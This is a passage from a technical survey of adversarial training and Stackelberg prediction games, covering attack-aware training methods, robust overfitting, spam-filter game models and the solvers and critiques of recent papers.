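At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA training is no more robust than PGD training, though it is 1.7 points more accurate on clean images. By the end of training, the PGD-trained model has deteriorated, and the BETA-trained model is more robust by over five points when tested with 40-step PGD but by only 1.5 points when tested with APGD.

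The algorithm holds the BETA attack fixed when the defender updates the model. Danskin's theorem would justify this if the defender and attacker optimized the same loss, but here they optimize different ones.

### The follower's reaction

When the model's parameters change, the loss changes for two reasons. The model treats the same altered input differently, and the attacker alters the input differently. If δ(θ) is the attack on model θ, the leader's total derivative is

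dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂δ.

Standard training computes only the first term. The second term captures the follower's reaction by multiplying how much the attack changes with θ by how much the defender's loss changes with the attack.

With an exact attack in a zero-sum game, each pixel's contribution to the reaction term is normally zero. If a pixel is strictly inside its allowed range, the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel must be zero, or the attacker could still raise the loss by changing it. At the edge of the range, the slope is usually nonzero and holds the pixel there, so a small change in θ doesn't move it. The reaction term is generally nonzero if the attacker has its own objective, as a spammer does, or stops early.

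The earlier loss 2θδ − δ² shows the effect of stopping the attack early. At θ = 0.5, the exact attack is δ = 0.5. An attacker that starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 0.25 reaches only δ = 0.5θ = 0.25.

| Attack steps | Slope with the attack fixed | Reaction term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Exact | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The total is the correct slope of the loss under the short attack, but that loss is not the loss under the worst attack. If the attacker stayed at zero, the slope would be 0 and the defender would learn nothing. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns of this case, in which a poor solution to the attacker's problem halts training.

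The defender can compute the reaction directly by unrolling the attack, which means writing each attack step as a function of θ and differentiating through the whole chain, as in the table. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies this to language models. Words can't change by small amounts, so the attacker perturbs embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The attacker tries to change the model's output as much as possible, and the defender's loss includes a penalty for that change. One or two attack steps were enough. The reaction term involves second derivatives, but only multiplied by a vector, which keeps the extra computation to about two backward passes.

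The experiments with unrolling aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than robustness. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, BERT-base averaged 81.5 after ordinary fine-tuning, 83.8 with SMART, an earlier adversarial method without the reaction term, and 84.5 with unrolling. On validation questions from Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool language models, the scores were 46.8, 47.8 and 49.3, respectively. SMART also updates the model differently, so the reaction term may not account for the whole difference between SMART and unrolling.

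Implicit differentiation ignores the attack steps and differentiates the condition that the final attack satisfies. In the example, the slope is zero at an optimal attack, so 2θ − 2δ = 0. Differentiating this gives dδ/dθ = 1, regardless of how the attacker found δ. In *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to Fast-AT, a form of adversarial training that reduces computation by having the attacker take a single step. That step uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. A tiny change in θ almost never flips a sign, so the attack doesn't change and the reaction term is zero, even though the attack may be far from optimal.

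Their method, Fast-BAT, makes the step proportional to the gradient itself, with a quadratic penalty on the step's length. The attack then changes smoothly with θ, and the optimality conditions give a formula for that change. Pixels at the limit of the budget contribute nothing to it. For the other pixels, Fast-BAT simplifies the formula by assuming that the loss has no curvature in the input, which is nearly true of ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results from their paper in percent, with the same ε in training and testing.

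| Method | Clean, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.39 | 41.87 | 44.15 | 12.49 |
| Two-step PGD | 81.97 | 41.73 | 68.04 | 15.40 |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97 | 45.19 | 68.16 | 18.79 |

Fast-BAT gains more than three points of robust accuracy over Fast-AT at the smaller budget and six at the larger one. It takes 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 23 for Fast-AT.

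Implicit differentiation requires the attacker to have a single best reply, and Fast-BAT meets this requirement only because it simplifies the attack problem. The original problem on a deep network can have many solutions, and δ(θ) may then jump when θ changes. Jiang, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Discretization Approach for Bilevel Optimization with Low-Dimensional and Non-Convex Lower-Level*, remove the requirement for followers with few variables. They cover the follower's options with k sample points and compare the follower's objective at those points. If the follower controls m variables, one part of their error bound shrinks like 1/k^(1/m), so halving that part takes 2^m times as many points. That is 4 times as many for two variables and about 10^925 times as many for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. The method could help when the attacker controls only a few variables,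 but not when it can change every pixel.

### When several attacks tie

Standard training also runs into trouble when several attacks tie for best. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew for tied attacks. Under Danskin's theorem, the worst-case loss changes in any given direction at the highest rate among all the tied attacks, so a step helps only if it lowers the loss under every one of them.

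Suppose two attacks tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of the loss under them are (3, 1) and (−1, 1). Moving the parameters by −s(3, 1), for a small s, lowers the loss under the first attack by 10s but raises it under the second by 2s, so the worst-case loss rises. A weighted average of the gradients, with weights of ¼ and ¾, is (0, 1), and a step against it lowers both losses. Latorre and colleagues' method generalizes this, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as collecting several attacks on the same input and looking for the best combination of their gradients.

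It is less clear how often ties matter in practice. In the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher reports the same pattern across restarts as Mądry and colleagues and concludes that the best attack is typically not unique. But when losses are similar rather than exactly tied, the gradient at the best attack is misleading only if the step is large enough for another attack to overtake it. On CIFAR-10, the new method made networks robust faster early in training if they had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales a network's internal values. For the usual networks, with ReLUs and batch normalisation, Latorre and colleagues found that PGD training still worked better, and they had no theory to explain it.

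### Collapse under single-step training

A weak training attack can make a model look robust when it is not. Robey and colleagues trained one network against a single-step gradient attack. By the end, its accuracy was 94.2% under that attack, 75.4% on clean images and 1.5% under ten-step PGD. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. A single sign step usually lands at the edge of the perturbation budget, so a model can score well against it by keeping the loss low there while leaving it high somewhere between the clean image and that edge. In the game, this corresponds to a defender whose commitment is good against a follower who can't search for a stronger attack.

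A larger budget makes the collapse more likely. Zhang and colleagues found that, without early stopping, the robust accuracy of Fast-AT fell sharply once the budget ε exceeded 8/255. Fast-BAT held up better, and giving the reaction term a suitable weight helped. But a second attack step with a random starting point also prevented most of the loss, without anticipating the attacker's reaction.

### Robust overfitting

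Multi-step training overfits more slowly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images but raises it on new attacked images. Deep networks trained without attacks have this problem much less. In one CIFAR-10 experiment that limited the overall size of each change rather than the change per pixel, stopping early cut the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the best methods of the time.

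The defender already does well in the training game, but that game uses a finite set of images, and the deployed model will receive new ones. A better solution to the game would therefore not necessarily help on those new images.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, trace robust overfitting to the sharp cut in learning rate that most training schedules include. Overfitting began as soon as they made the cut, whenever that was, and did not appear when they left it out. They explain this as a loss of balance between two optimisation procedures, a looser idea than an equilibrium. Smaller steps let the defender fit finer details and memorise the attacked training images, and the attacker can't match this improvement.

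Wang and colleagues suggest how memorising does harm. Say the attacker adds a faint dog-like pattern to a training photo of a cat, and the model answers "dog". After the learning-rate cut, the model memorises that this photo, pattern included, is a cat, and so learns to treat the pattern partly as evidence for "cat". An attacker can then make the model label a new photo of a dog "cat" by strengthening the dog-like pattern in it. If this is right, the more often the model mistook one class for another on training images before the cut, the more often it should make the reverse mistake on test images afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that this correlation grew after the cut and was almost absent without one. They also found that overfitting was worst when ε was about 10/255 and weaker for larger budgets, which fits the idea that a strong enough attacker can keep up with the model.

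The proposed remedy, ReBAT, cuts the learning rate by less and penalises differences between the model's predictions and those of a running average of its past versions. On CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network, PGD training reached 47.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint but ended at 42.3%. ReBAT reached 51.1% at its best checkpoint and ended at 51.2%. On a larger network, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 45.9% with PGD training and stayed at 54.8% with ReBAT.

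Robey and colleagues instead blame the attacker's use of cross-entropy, and in their table the decline almost disappears with BETA. But ReBAT also removes the decline, and its attacker still maximises cross-entropy, so the objective can't be the whole cause. BETA also makes nine searches where PGD makes one, and under Wang and colleagues' account, a stronger training attack should also reduce the decline. In 2025, Liu and colleagues designed a method in which the attacker shifts the whole data distribution, to reduce robust overfitting with a provable guarantee.

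## Stackelberg prediction games: an attacker with its own goals and costs

Adversarial training assumes an attacker who wants the model to fail and can change each input by up to ε without penalty. Spammers and fraudsters instead want to make money, and they care about the filter's errors only when those errors help them do so. Brückner and Scheffer contrast a fraudster, who wants the most profit from stolen account details, with an email provider, which wants to catch most spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail. Changing a message also has drawbacks for the spammer, who has to update the templates on the network of hijacked computers that sends the campaign, and each change of wording can make the sales pitch less clear.

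A defender who treats such an attacker as purely hostile may deploy the wrong filter. Suppose one filter has an error rate of 10% if spammers reword their messages lightly and 40% if they rewrite them completely, while a second filter has error rates of 20% and 25%. A min-max defender deploys the second filter because its worst-case error rate is 25% rather than 40%. But if a complete rewrite costs more than the extra deliveries would earn, spammers will only reword lightly, and the defender will have an error rate of 20% instead of the 10% the first filter would have given.

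### The two cost functions

The Stackelberg prediction game, which Brückner and Scheffer introduced in 2011, gives each player a cost of its own to minimise. The defender commits to a list of weights w and gives each message x, written as a list of numbers, the score w·x. A positive score means spam. The attacker sees the weights and turns each message x into x′. If every message counts equally, the costs are

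defender's cost = the average of ℓ_D(w·x′, y) + (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

attacker's cost = the average of [ ℓ_A(w·x′) + (ρ/2) · ‖x′ − x‖² ]

Here y is the true label, +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, ℓ_D and ℓ_A are the players' losses, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. λ sets the strength of the usual penalty on large weights. ρ, which is unrelated to the function ρ(θ) in robust training, sets the strength of the attacker's penalty for changing a message. This penalty is proportional to the squared distance, so moving a message twice as far makes it four times as large.

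Neither player has next year's mail, so both averages use the training messages, altered as the attacker would alter them. The full model also lets each player weight the messages differently. For instance, a provider can count a blocked invoice more heavily than a missed advertisement.

The attacker's loss, as written here, does not depend on the label. Brückner and Scheffer call the second player the data generator, which represents everyone who sends email, including legitimate senders. All of them want their messages delivered, and a high score makes delivery less likely whether or not the message is spam. For email, ℓ_A can therefore increase with the score.

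### How the attacker responds

Once the weights are fixed, the attacker can deal with each message separately. It picks the x′ that minimises ℓ_A(w·x′) + (ρ/2)‖x′ − x‖². A change at right angles to w would cost something and leave the score as it was, so the best change lies along w. Setting the gradient with respect to x′ to zero gives its size:

ℓ_A′(w·x′) · w + ρ(x′ − x) = 0, so x′ = x − (ℓ_A′(w·x′) / ρ) · w.

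The factor ℓ_A′(w·x′) is the slope of the attacker's loss at the new score. A steeper slope pushes the message further against the weight vector, and a higher price ρ holds it back. Multiplying both sides by w turns this into a rule for the score:

new score = old score − (slope / ρ) · ‖w‖².

In the simplest case the attacker's loss is the score itself, so the slope is always 1. If w = (2, 1), then ‖w‖² = 5. With ρ = 10, the attacker moves each message by (−0.2, −0.1) and its score falls by 0.5. With ρ = 2, the score falls by 2.5. A spam message that starts at 2.5 would therefore still score 2.0 when ρ = 10, but would drop to 0, the decision boundary, when ρ = 2.

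Doubling the weights to (4, 2) raises ‖w‖² to 20, so with ρ = 10 the attacker now lowers the score by 2.0, four times as much as before. Each unit of movement lowers the score by twice as much, which leads the attacker to move the message twice as far. The scores of unaltered messages only double.

The scale of the weights matters here, unlike against an attacker with a budget. That attacker lowered the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Doubling the weights doubled both the margin and this reduction, so rescaling a model never changed which inputs it got right. If we now multiply w = (2, 1) by a number s and keep ρ = 2, the spam message with an original score of 2.5 has a score of 2.5s − 2.5s² after the attack. This score is 0 at s = 1 and −5 at s = 2, with a maximum of 0.625 at s = ½. A defender who anticipates the attacker's response therefore has a reason to keep the weights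 small even without the penalty λ. The defender would miss this by holding the altered messages fixed while updating w, as robust training does.

Brückner and Scheffer also use a logistic loss for the attacker, ln(1 + e^z) for a score z. Its slope rises from nearly 0 at very low scores to nearly 1 at very high ones. The slope in the formula depends on the new score, so the equation must be solved numerically. With w = (2, 1) and ρ = 2, a spam message's score falls from 2.5 to about 0.78, while an honest message's score falls only from −2.5 to about −2.66. The honest message was already getting through, so its sender gains little by lowering the score further. Under the linear loss, both scores would have fallen by 2.5.

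This formula lets the defender replace the nested problem with a single one by substituting the attacker's response into its own cost function and minimising over w, with one equation per message determining the response. Standard solvers can handle this, although they may stop at a local optimum. Bilevel problems in general are much harder, and are NP-hard even when all the objectives and constraints are linear. The substitution requires that the attacker's loss be convex and differentiable, and that the attacker be able to move a message to any point in feature space.

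### Older methods as special cases

A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss with a penalty on large weights. The hinge loss penalizes any message that does not clear the boundary by a margin of 1. Suppose the defender uses this loss and the attacker uses the linear one. For messages to have that margin after the attack, spam must start with a score of at least 1 + κ and honest mail with a score of at most −(1 − κ), where κ = ‖w‖²/ρ is the drop in score. In the example with w = (2, 1) and ρ = 10, the thresholds are 1.5 and −0.5. Brückner and Scheffer show that this is the support vector machine with uneven margins, an earlier method that uses a larger margin on one side of the boundary than on the other. In the game, the attacker's costs determine how uneven the margins are. As ρ grows, these costs discourage the attacker from changing messages, κ shrinks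 to zero, and the classifier becomes an ordinary support vector machine.

They justify the wider margin for spam by saying that spam varies greatly while honest mail stays almost unmodified. But when all messages have equal weight, the linear loss lowers every score by the same κ. A defender with a separate threshold that senders couldn't influence could lower it by κ and cancel the attack. The attack changes the filter only because this model keeps the threshold at zero. Their justification fits the logistic loss better.

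Setting ℓ_A to minus the defender's loss makes the attacker zero-sum again. Brückner and Scheffer then replace the penalty on changes with a limit on how far each message may move. With the hinge loss, they obtain the support vector machine for invariances, which trains on the worst of a set of allowed changes to each input. Brückner's thesis *Prediction Games* (2012), which extends this work, more cautiously calls the result a variant of that method, with the allowed changes filling a ball around each message. This is min-max robust training with a ball in place of the limit on each pixel.

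The penalty and the limit are interchangeable only when the weights are fixed. Doubling the weights doubles the drop in an attacked score under a limit, but quadruples it under a penalty if the attack is still worth making. A defender choosing the weights would therefore face a different problem in each case.

### When the attacker has several best responses

Real words complicate this because the attacker can only keep or delete each one. Suppose two suspicious words have weights w = (2, 1) and a spam message contains both, so x = (1, 1) and the score is 3. The attacker has the linear loss with ρ = 2, so deleting one word carries a penalty of ρ/2 = 1.

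| The attacker deletes | Score | Price of the change | Attacker's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| the first word | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the second word | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| both words | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Deleting the first word and deleting both are equally good for the attacker. They are not equally good for the defender, whose hinge loss is 0 at a score of 1 but 1 at a score of 0. An optimistic defender assumes that the attacker will stop at one word. A pessimistic defender assumes that it will delete both, and solves

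minimise over w the maximum of the defender's cost over the attacker's best responses to w.

As Brückner points out, this differs from min-max training because the maximum covers only the attacker's best responses, not every attack it could make. In the two-filter example, a pessimistic defender would still ignore the complete rewrite, because spammers would lose money on it.

Benfield and colleagues chose pessimism in their 2024 paper because spammers won't help the provider, but they allow that optimism may be reasonable for poisoning attacks, where the defender moves last and isn't trying to harm anyone. Pessimism need not leave the defender much worse off. If the defender lowers the second weight from 1 to 0.99, deleting that word is no longer worthwhile for the attacker, and the attacked message keeps a score of 0.99.

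Brückner and Scheffer state their game in the pessimistic form, but under their other assumptions the optimistic form would give the same result. A convex loss plus a squared distance is strictly convex, so the attacker has exactly one best point in the feature space. In the two-word example, an attacker who could delete part of a word would remove the first word and half of the second, moving the message to (0, 0.5), which gives a score of 0.5. Several messages may share a point in the feature space, such as two with the same words in a different order, but the filter gives them all the same score, so it makes no difference to the defender which one arrives.

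Benfield and colleagues dropped these assumptions in 2024. They require neither convexity nor a single best response, and they don't pass the messages through a feature map, the step that turns words into continuous coordinates. Their attacker instead chooses how often each word appears. For each word in each message there is a random number z between 0 and 1, drawn in advance, and the attacker sets two parameters per word, α and β. The word's value is

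( tanh(α(z − β)) + 1 ) / 2,

a smooth version of a switch that flips from 0 to 1 when z passes β. With α = 100 and β = 0.8, the value is practically 0 at z = 0.5 and practically 1 at z = 0.9, so the word appears in about a fifth of the messages. The attacker can then adjust smooth parameters even though almost every word ends up simply present or absent.

They prove that this attacker can have several best responses, but the proof shows less than it seems to. For a single message, it replaces α with −α and β with 2z − β, which leaves the formula's value unchanged. At z = 0.9, for instance, the pairs (100, 0.8) and (−100, 1.0) both switch the word on. Both pairs describe the same message, so the defender's loss is the same for each and pessimism doesn't affect it.

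A more practical weakness is that this attacker faces no penalty for changing a message. Its ideal message would contain every word with a negative weight and none with a positive weight, whatever the spammer was trying to sell. The training procedure searches only for a point where the relevant slopes are zero, and Benfield and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on where the attacker started. Starting from the word frequencies in a sample of real messages was the most reliable approach. This starting point seems to have partly replaced the older model's penalty on changes.

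In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) added an explicit limit on the attacker's changes. They represent each message as an embedding, a list of numbers from a language model, and require the altered embedding to have a minimum cosine similarity to the original. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. They argue that it suits text better than the straight-line distance used in the 2011 model, because the angle between embeddings reflects similarity of meaning.

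Their example is a scam message warning that the reader's account has been compromised. Rewording it to say that the account is in danger fooled a small test filter, with a similarity of 0.992 to the original and an attacker's loss of 0.869. A string of random letters had a lower loss, 0.443, so an unrestricted attacker would have preferred it, although it could not deceive anyone. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 rules out the string, which scored 0.735.

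The limit doesn't stop an attacker from scaling an embedding, because cosine similarity ignores length. Multiplying every number in the embedding by ten leaves the similarity unchanged, and if w·x is already negative, it lowers the score further. The attacker can repeat this forever, so it has no best response. Fixing the length of the embeddings as well would prevent this.

Ties can also occur in this version, but they are harmless. The attacker no longer weighs a lower score against a penalty, and its loss for a spam message rises steadily with the score. Two messages that are equally good for the attacker must have equal scores, so they hurt the defender equally. In the two-word example, the tie mattered because one attack had a smaller penalty and the other lowered the score more. Any advantage of the newer models over the 2011 one therefore probably comes more from how they represent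 messages and limit changes than from pessimism.

### An attacker with a target

Some attackers want a particular output rather than the lowest possible score. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, imagine a surveyor who values houses with a model. One house is 1 km from the nearest station and the model values it at £500,000. An otherwise identical house is 4 km away and gets a lower value, so its owner is tempted to understate the distance. The owner's loss is the squared difference between the model's valuation and a target somewhat above the true value. A limit on the change keeps the simulated lie plausible. Without it, the owner might claim to live next to the station, which the surveyor would easily notice.

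*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) also gives the attacker a target, but penalizes changes instead of limiting them. If the penalty is γ times the squared distance, then by the same derivation as before, the attacker closes a fraction ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² + γ) of the gap between the original prediction and the target. With w = (2, 1) and γ = 5, this is half the gap. Doubling the weights raises the fraction to 80%. Larger weights still help the attacker, but the target caps the damage because an attacker of this kind doesn't want to push the prediction past it.

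### How realistic the attacker is

All these models assume that the attacker minimises a known cost. This is less demanding than playing an equilibrium with simultaneous moves, because the attacker already knows the model's weights and only has to solve an ordinary optimisation problem. Even so, Brückner and Scheffer acknowledge that a spammer may rely on rules of thumb and trial and error. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) studied the version with simultaneous moves in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*. They could not be certain that real spammers play the equilibrium, and for one experiment they simulated spammers who did.

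Brückner further assumes that players treat each round separately, arguing that spammers rent their networks of hijacked computers and want a profit from every campaign. The assumption excludes an attacker who takes a loss on one batch of messages to learn what the filter blocks, then profits from the next.

A defender who misestimates the attacker's cost parameter ρ can let spam through or block honest messages. With w = (2, 1) as before, a defender who assumes ρ = 10 expects a spam message with an original score of 1.5 to end up at 1.0. If ρ is actually 2, the message ends up at −1.0 and gets through. Conversely, a defender who assumes ρ = 2 expects every score to fall by 2.5 and tolerates honest messages that score as high as 1.5. If ρ is actually 10, such a message falls only to 1.0 and the filter blocks it.

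The attacker's ρ is hard to estimate. Brückner and colleagues trained filters on messages from the oldest 2,000 emails in each collection and tuned both players' parameters on the next 2,000, hoping that the newer mail would already show how senders were adapting. The defender's penalty could be tuned this way. But ρ had almost no effect on performance on the tuning mail, although it did affect performance on the later test mail, so they used fixed values instead. The minimum similarity in the 2025 model is also hard to estimate. Benfield and colleagues note that a defender could estimate it from pairs of original and altered messages, but a provider is unlikely to have every earlier draft of a spam email.

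The model pools all senders into one player, even though most honest people never think about spam filters when they write. The logistic loss largely corrects for this, as the example with scores of 2.5 and −2.5 suggests. At ρ = 4, Brückner and Scheffer's model predicted an average of 14.6 added and 17.6 deleted words per spam message, against 1.4 and 1.6 per honest one. At ρ = 64, it still predicted 7.1 additions and 8.7 deletions per spam message, but none for honest mail. Honest senders whose mail scores close to the boundary have the most reason to adapt, and Brückner and Scheffer mention newsletters as a likely case of honest mail written with the filter in mind.

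Differences among spammers are harder for the model to handle. Suppose half of them face a price of 2 and half a price of 10. Under the linear loss with w = (2, 1), their messages' scores fall by 2.5 and 0.5 respectively, or 1.5 on average. A defender who plans for the average expects a spam message that starts at 2.4 to end up at 0.9, where it is still classified as spam. If the sender faces the lower price, the message ends up at −0.1 and is classified as legitimate. The model's separate weights for each message could represent such differences, but Brückner and Scheffer had no information from which to set them and gave every message the same weight.

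The assumption of continuous features is false for words. Brückner and Scheffer record which words each email contains and convert these records into coordinates that each combine many words. Their theorem requires every point in the new space to correspond to some message, but a finite vocabulary yields only finitely many records. The actual attack can therefore differ from the predicted one. For the two-word message with ρ = 10, the formula predicts that the score will fall from 3 to 2.5. Deleting one word would add 5 to the spammer's cost and lower the score by at most 2, so a spammer who can only delete whole words would leave the message alone.

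Feature maps are still used, for example in the pessimistic spam model of *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026). They also hide what the attacker did, because a point in the converted space can't be read as a message. Partly for this reason, Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho keep the original features in their regression model. The defender can then see which features the attacker altered and by how much. A feature is a weak spot if a small change to it shifts the prediction. Continuous changes are also more natural in this model, since an owner can understate a distance by any amount. The same is true of some card fraud, where thieves adjust how much they charge per transaction and per day to avoid setting off an alarm.

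## Solving prediction games and testing them on spam, fake reviews and fraud

To find the leader's best filter, a provider has to solve a bilevel problem. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. They are NP-hard even when all the objectives and constraints are linear, because a follower can force yes-or-no choices on the leader.

Suppose the leader picks a number x between 0 and 1, and the follower then picks the largest y that exceeds neither x nor 1 − x. The follower's y is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive anywhere in between. If the leader's objective penalizes y heavily enough, the leader has to set x to 0 or 1. With 50 such numbers, the leader must choose among 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion. Adding linear constraints that link the choices turns the task into integer programming, a standard NP-hard problem.

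The limits on the follower cause the difficulty by putting a kink in its response at x = ½. Brückner and Scheffer likewise attribute most of the difficulty in prediction games to the constraints on the attacker.

The usual remedy is to replace the attacker's problem with the conditions that its solution must satisfy. If the attacker's moves are unlimited and its cost is smooth and convex, the only condition is that the slope of the cost is zero. Brückner and Scheffer used this condition to turn their nested problem into a single one. Each limit on the attacker's moves adds a condition that either the attack is at the limit or the limit has no influence on it. General methods relax these either-or conditions, but Brückner and Scheffer warn that such methods may not reach even a local optimum and can handle only small problems. They therefore let their attacker move a message anywhere in feature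 space.

When the attacker's loss function is not convex, a point of zero slope may not be a best response. Benfield and colleagues still search for such points in their 2024 spam model, which for 1,000 words means solving 5,000 equations in 3,001 unknowns. Their solver reached the required precision in every run they plotted, but this is weak evidence that it found good attacks, because the smooth switch that turns a word on or off is almost flat away from its threshold β. At the starting steepness of α = 1,000, a random number z only 0.02 from β gives a slope below 10⁻¹⁴. The attacker can therefore meet the zero-slope condition almost anywhere, which probably explains why the results depend so much on the starting point.

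### Squared loss

One version of the game has a fast and exact solution. It is the version described earlier, in which the attacker has a target z and pays γ times the squared distance by which it moves the input, with squared loss for both players. After the attacker's best response, the prediction is

(w·x + αz) / (1 + α), where α = ‖w‖²/γ.

This is a weighted average of the original prediction and the attacker's target, and the weights depend on the model only through the single number α.

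In an example with one input, x = 2, the true value is 1, the attacker's target is 4 and γ = 1. A weight of ½ predicts the value correctly without an attack, but the attacker raises the prediction to 1.6. The defender does better with a weight of ⅓, which predicts 0.67 before the attack and the true value of 1 after it.

Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding showed how to solve this game to global optimality in 2020. Their method picks a candidate for the lowest possible loss, checks whether any model can achieve it, and halves the range of remaining candidates. Each check requires solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices, and a typical run needs about 30 checks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, showed that one semidefinite program is enough. They used the S-lemma, a theorem about quadratic functions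 under a single quadratic constraint, to prove that this program has the same optimal value as the original problem. The constraint here is the equation linking α to the weights. They then split the large matrix condition into many small ones, which gives a second-order cone program, a convex problem that is much easier to solve.

On artificial data with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the 2020 method took 7,496 seconds, or just over two hours. The single semidefinite program took 178 seconds. The cone program took 0.37 seconds, plus 0.41 seconds for the matrix decomposition that prepares it. The paper reports a speedup of more than 20,000 times, which falls to about 9,700 times when the decomposition is included.

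For larger problems the decomposition becomes the bottleneck. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoid it with a change of variables:

u = 2w / (√γ (1 + α)), v = (α − 1) / (α + 1).

Since ‖u‖² + v² = 1, every model corresponds to a point on a sphere. The attacked prediction becomes z/2 + (√γ/2) u·x + (v/2) z, which is linear in u and v, so the defender only has to solve a least-squares problem on the sphere. In the example, the best weight of ⅓ corresponds to the point (0.6, −0.8). Fast solvers for such problems already existed. They multiply vectors by the data matrix, which takes less time when most entries are zero, as in data that record which words a message contains.

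On data with 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, where one entry in 10,000 was nonzero, the new approach took 0.037 seconds. The cone program took 991 seconds, including 912 for the decomposition. The gain was smaller on data without zeros. With 5,000 examples and 10,000 features, the new approach took 1.6 seconds and the cone program took 95.

*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, from April 2026, presents the latest algorithm in this line. The algorithm alternates between solving the least-squares problem without the sphere constraint and moving the result to the nearest point on the sphere, while a correction term pulls the two solutions together. The matrix in the least-squares step never changes, so the algorithm factorises it only once. The table gives running times in seconds for the large sparse problem, taken from each paper and measured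 on different computers.

| Method | Measured in 2022 | Measured in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cone program (2021) | 991 | 342 |
| Sphere solver (2022) | 0.037 | 1.347 |
| Alternating algorithm (2026) | – | 0.684 |

In the 2026 measurements, the new algorithm is twice as fast as the 2022 solver. But the older solver ran 36 times slower in those measurements than it did in 2022, even though the computer ran the cone program almost three times faster. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the claimed improvement is doubtful. The older solver was faster when there were many more examples than features, taking 2.8 seconds for 90,000 examples while the new algorithm took 9.0.

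The guarantee of global optimality in the 2026 paper does not hold either. The proof shows that the algorithm ends at a point satisfying the first-order conditions, then assumes that every such point is a global optimum. But a point on a sphere can satisfy these conditions and be only a local minimum. Suppose γ = 1 and there are two inputs, x = 2 with a true value of 0.5 and a target of 0, and x = 0 with a true value of 2 and a target of 4. A weight of 1 gives attacked predictions of 1 and 2, for a total squared error of 0.25. A weight of −1 gives −1 and 2, for an error of 2.25, but any small change to that weight increases the error. If the algorithm starts there with a penalty parameter of 10 and no initial correction, it stays there. In the paper's experiments on real data, however, the algorithm's losses agreed with those of the cone program to within one part in 10,000.

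Those data sets contain no real attackers. One covers 1,599 red wines, and the experimenters assume that producers alter the measurements of any wine scoring below 6, or below 8 in a harsher version, to reach that score. For other data sets, the assumption is that people misstate their details to lower an insurance premium. Such tests can show that a solver finds the best model against the assumed attacker, but not that real producers or policyholders behave as assumed.

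### Pessimistic games

Squared loss gives the attacker a unique best response. When the attacker has several best responses, a pessimistic defender has to find the most harmful one, which adds a third optimisation problem between the other two. Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, handle this with SiPBA, a method that maintains two trial attacks. The first is a benchmark, optimised to serve the attacker as well as possible. The second is optimised to do the defender as much damage as possible, with a penalty if it serves the attacker less well than the benchmark does. As the penalty grows, the second attack has to stay among the attacker's best responses. In the earlier example with two suspicious words, it would delete both.

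Each round of SiPBA takes one gradient step for each trial attack and one for the model, without fully solving any of the inner problems. On an artificial problem with 100 variables at each level, SiPBA came close to the known solution in about 1 second, while two earlier gradient methods took 4 and 87 seconds.

The convergence proof requires the defender's loss to be strongly concave in the attack, meaning that it curves downwards as the attack varies. The hinge loss and cross-entropy, which Cao and colleagues use for their spam filters, are convex instead. The proof therefore does not cover those filters, and the evidence for using SiPBA on spam is experimental.

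### Filters tested on later mail

In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer tested their game on four collections of email. The first contained 169,612 messages from an email provider, dated June 2007 to April 2010. The second combined 128,117 messages from public mailing lists and a spam trap, dated 1999 to 2006. The third contained 108,178 private emails and newsletters from 2005 to 2010. The fourth was TREC 2007, a public benchmark with 75,496 messages from April to July 2007.

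They sorted each collection by date and set aside the oldest 4,000 messages for training. From these they drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, trained every type of filter on them, and repeated this 20 times with new draws. They then divided the later mail into 20 consecutive periods and measured the filters' F-measure in each. The F-measure combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks.

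This gives 80 comparisons between any two methods, 20 for each collection. The table shows how often the Stackelberg filter with logistic loss was significantly better or worse than each alternative, at the 5% level.

| Compared with | Better | Worse |
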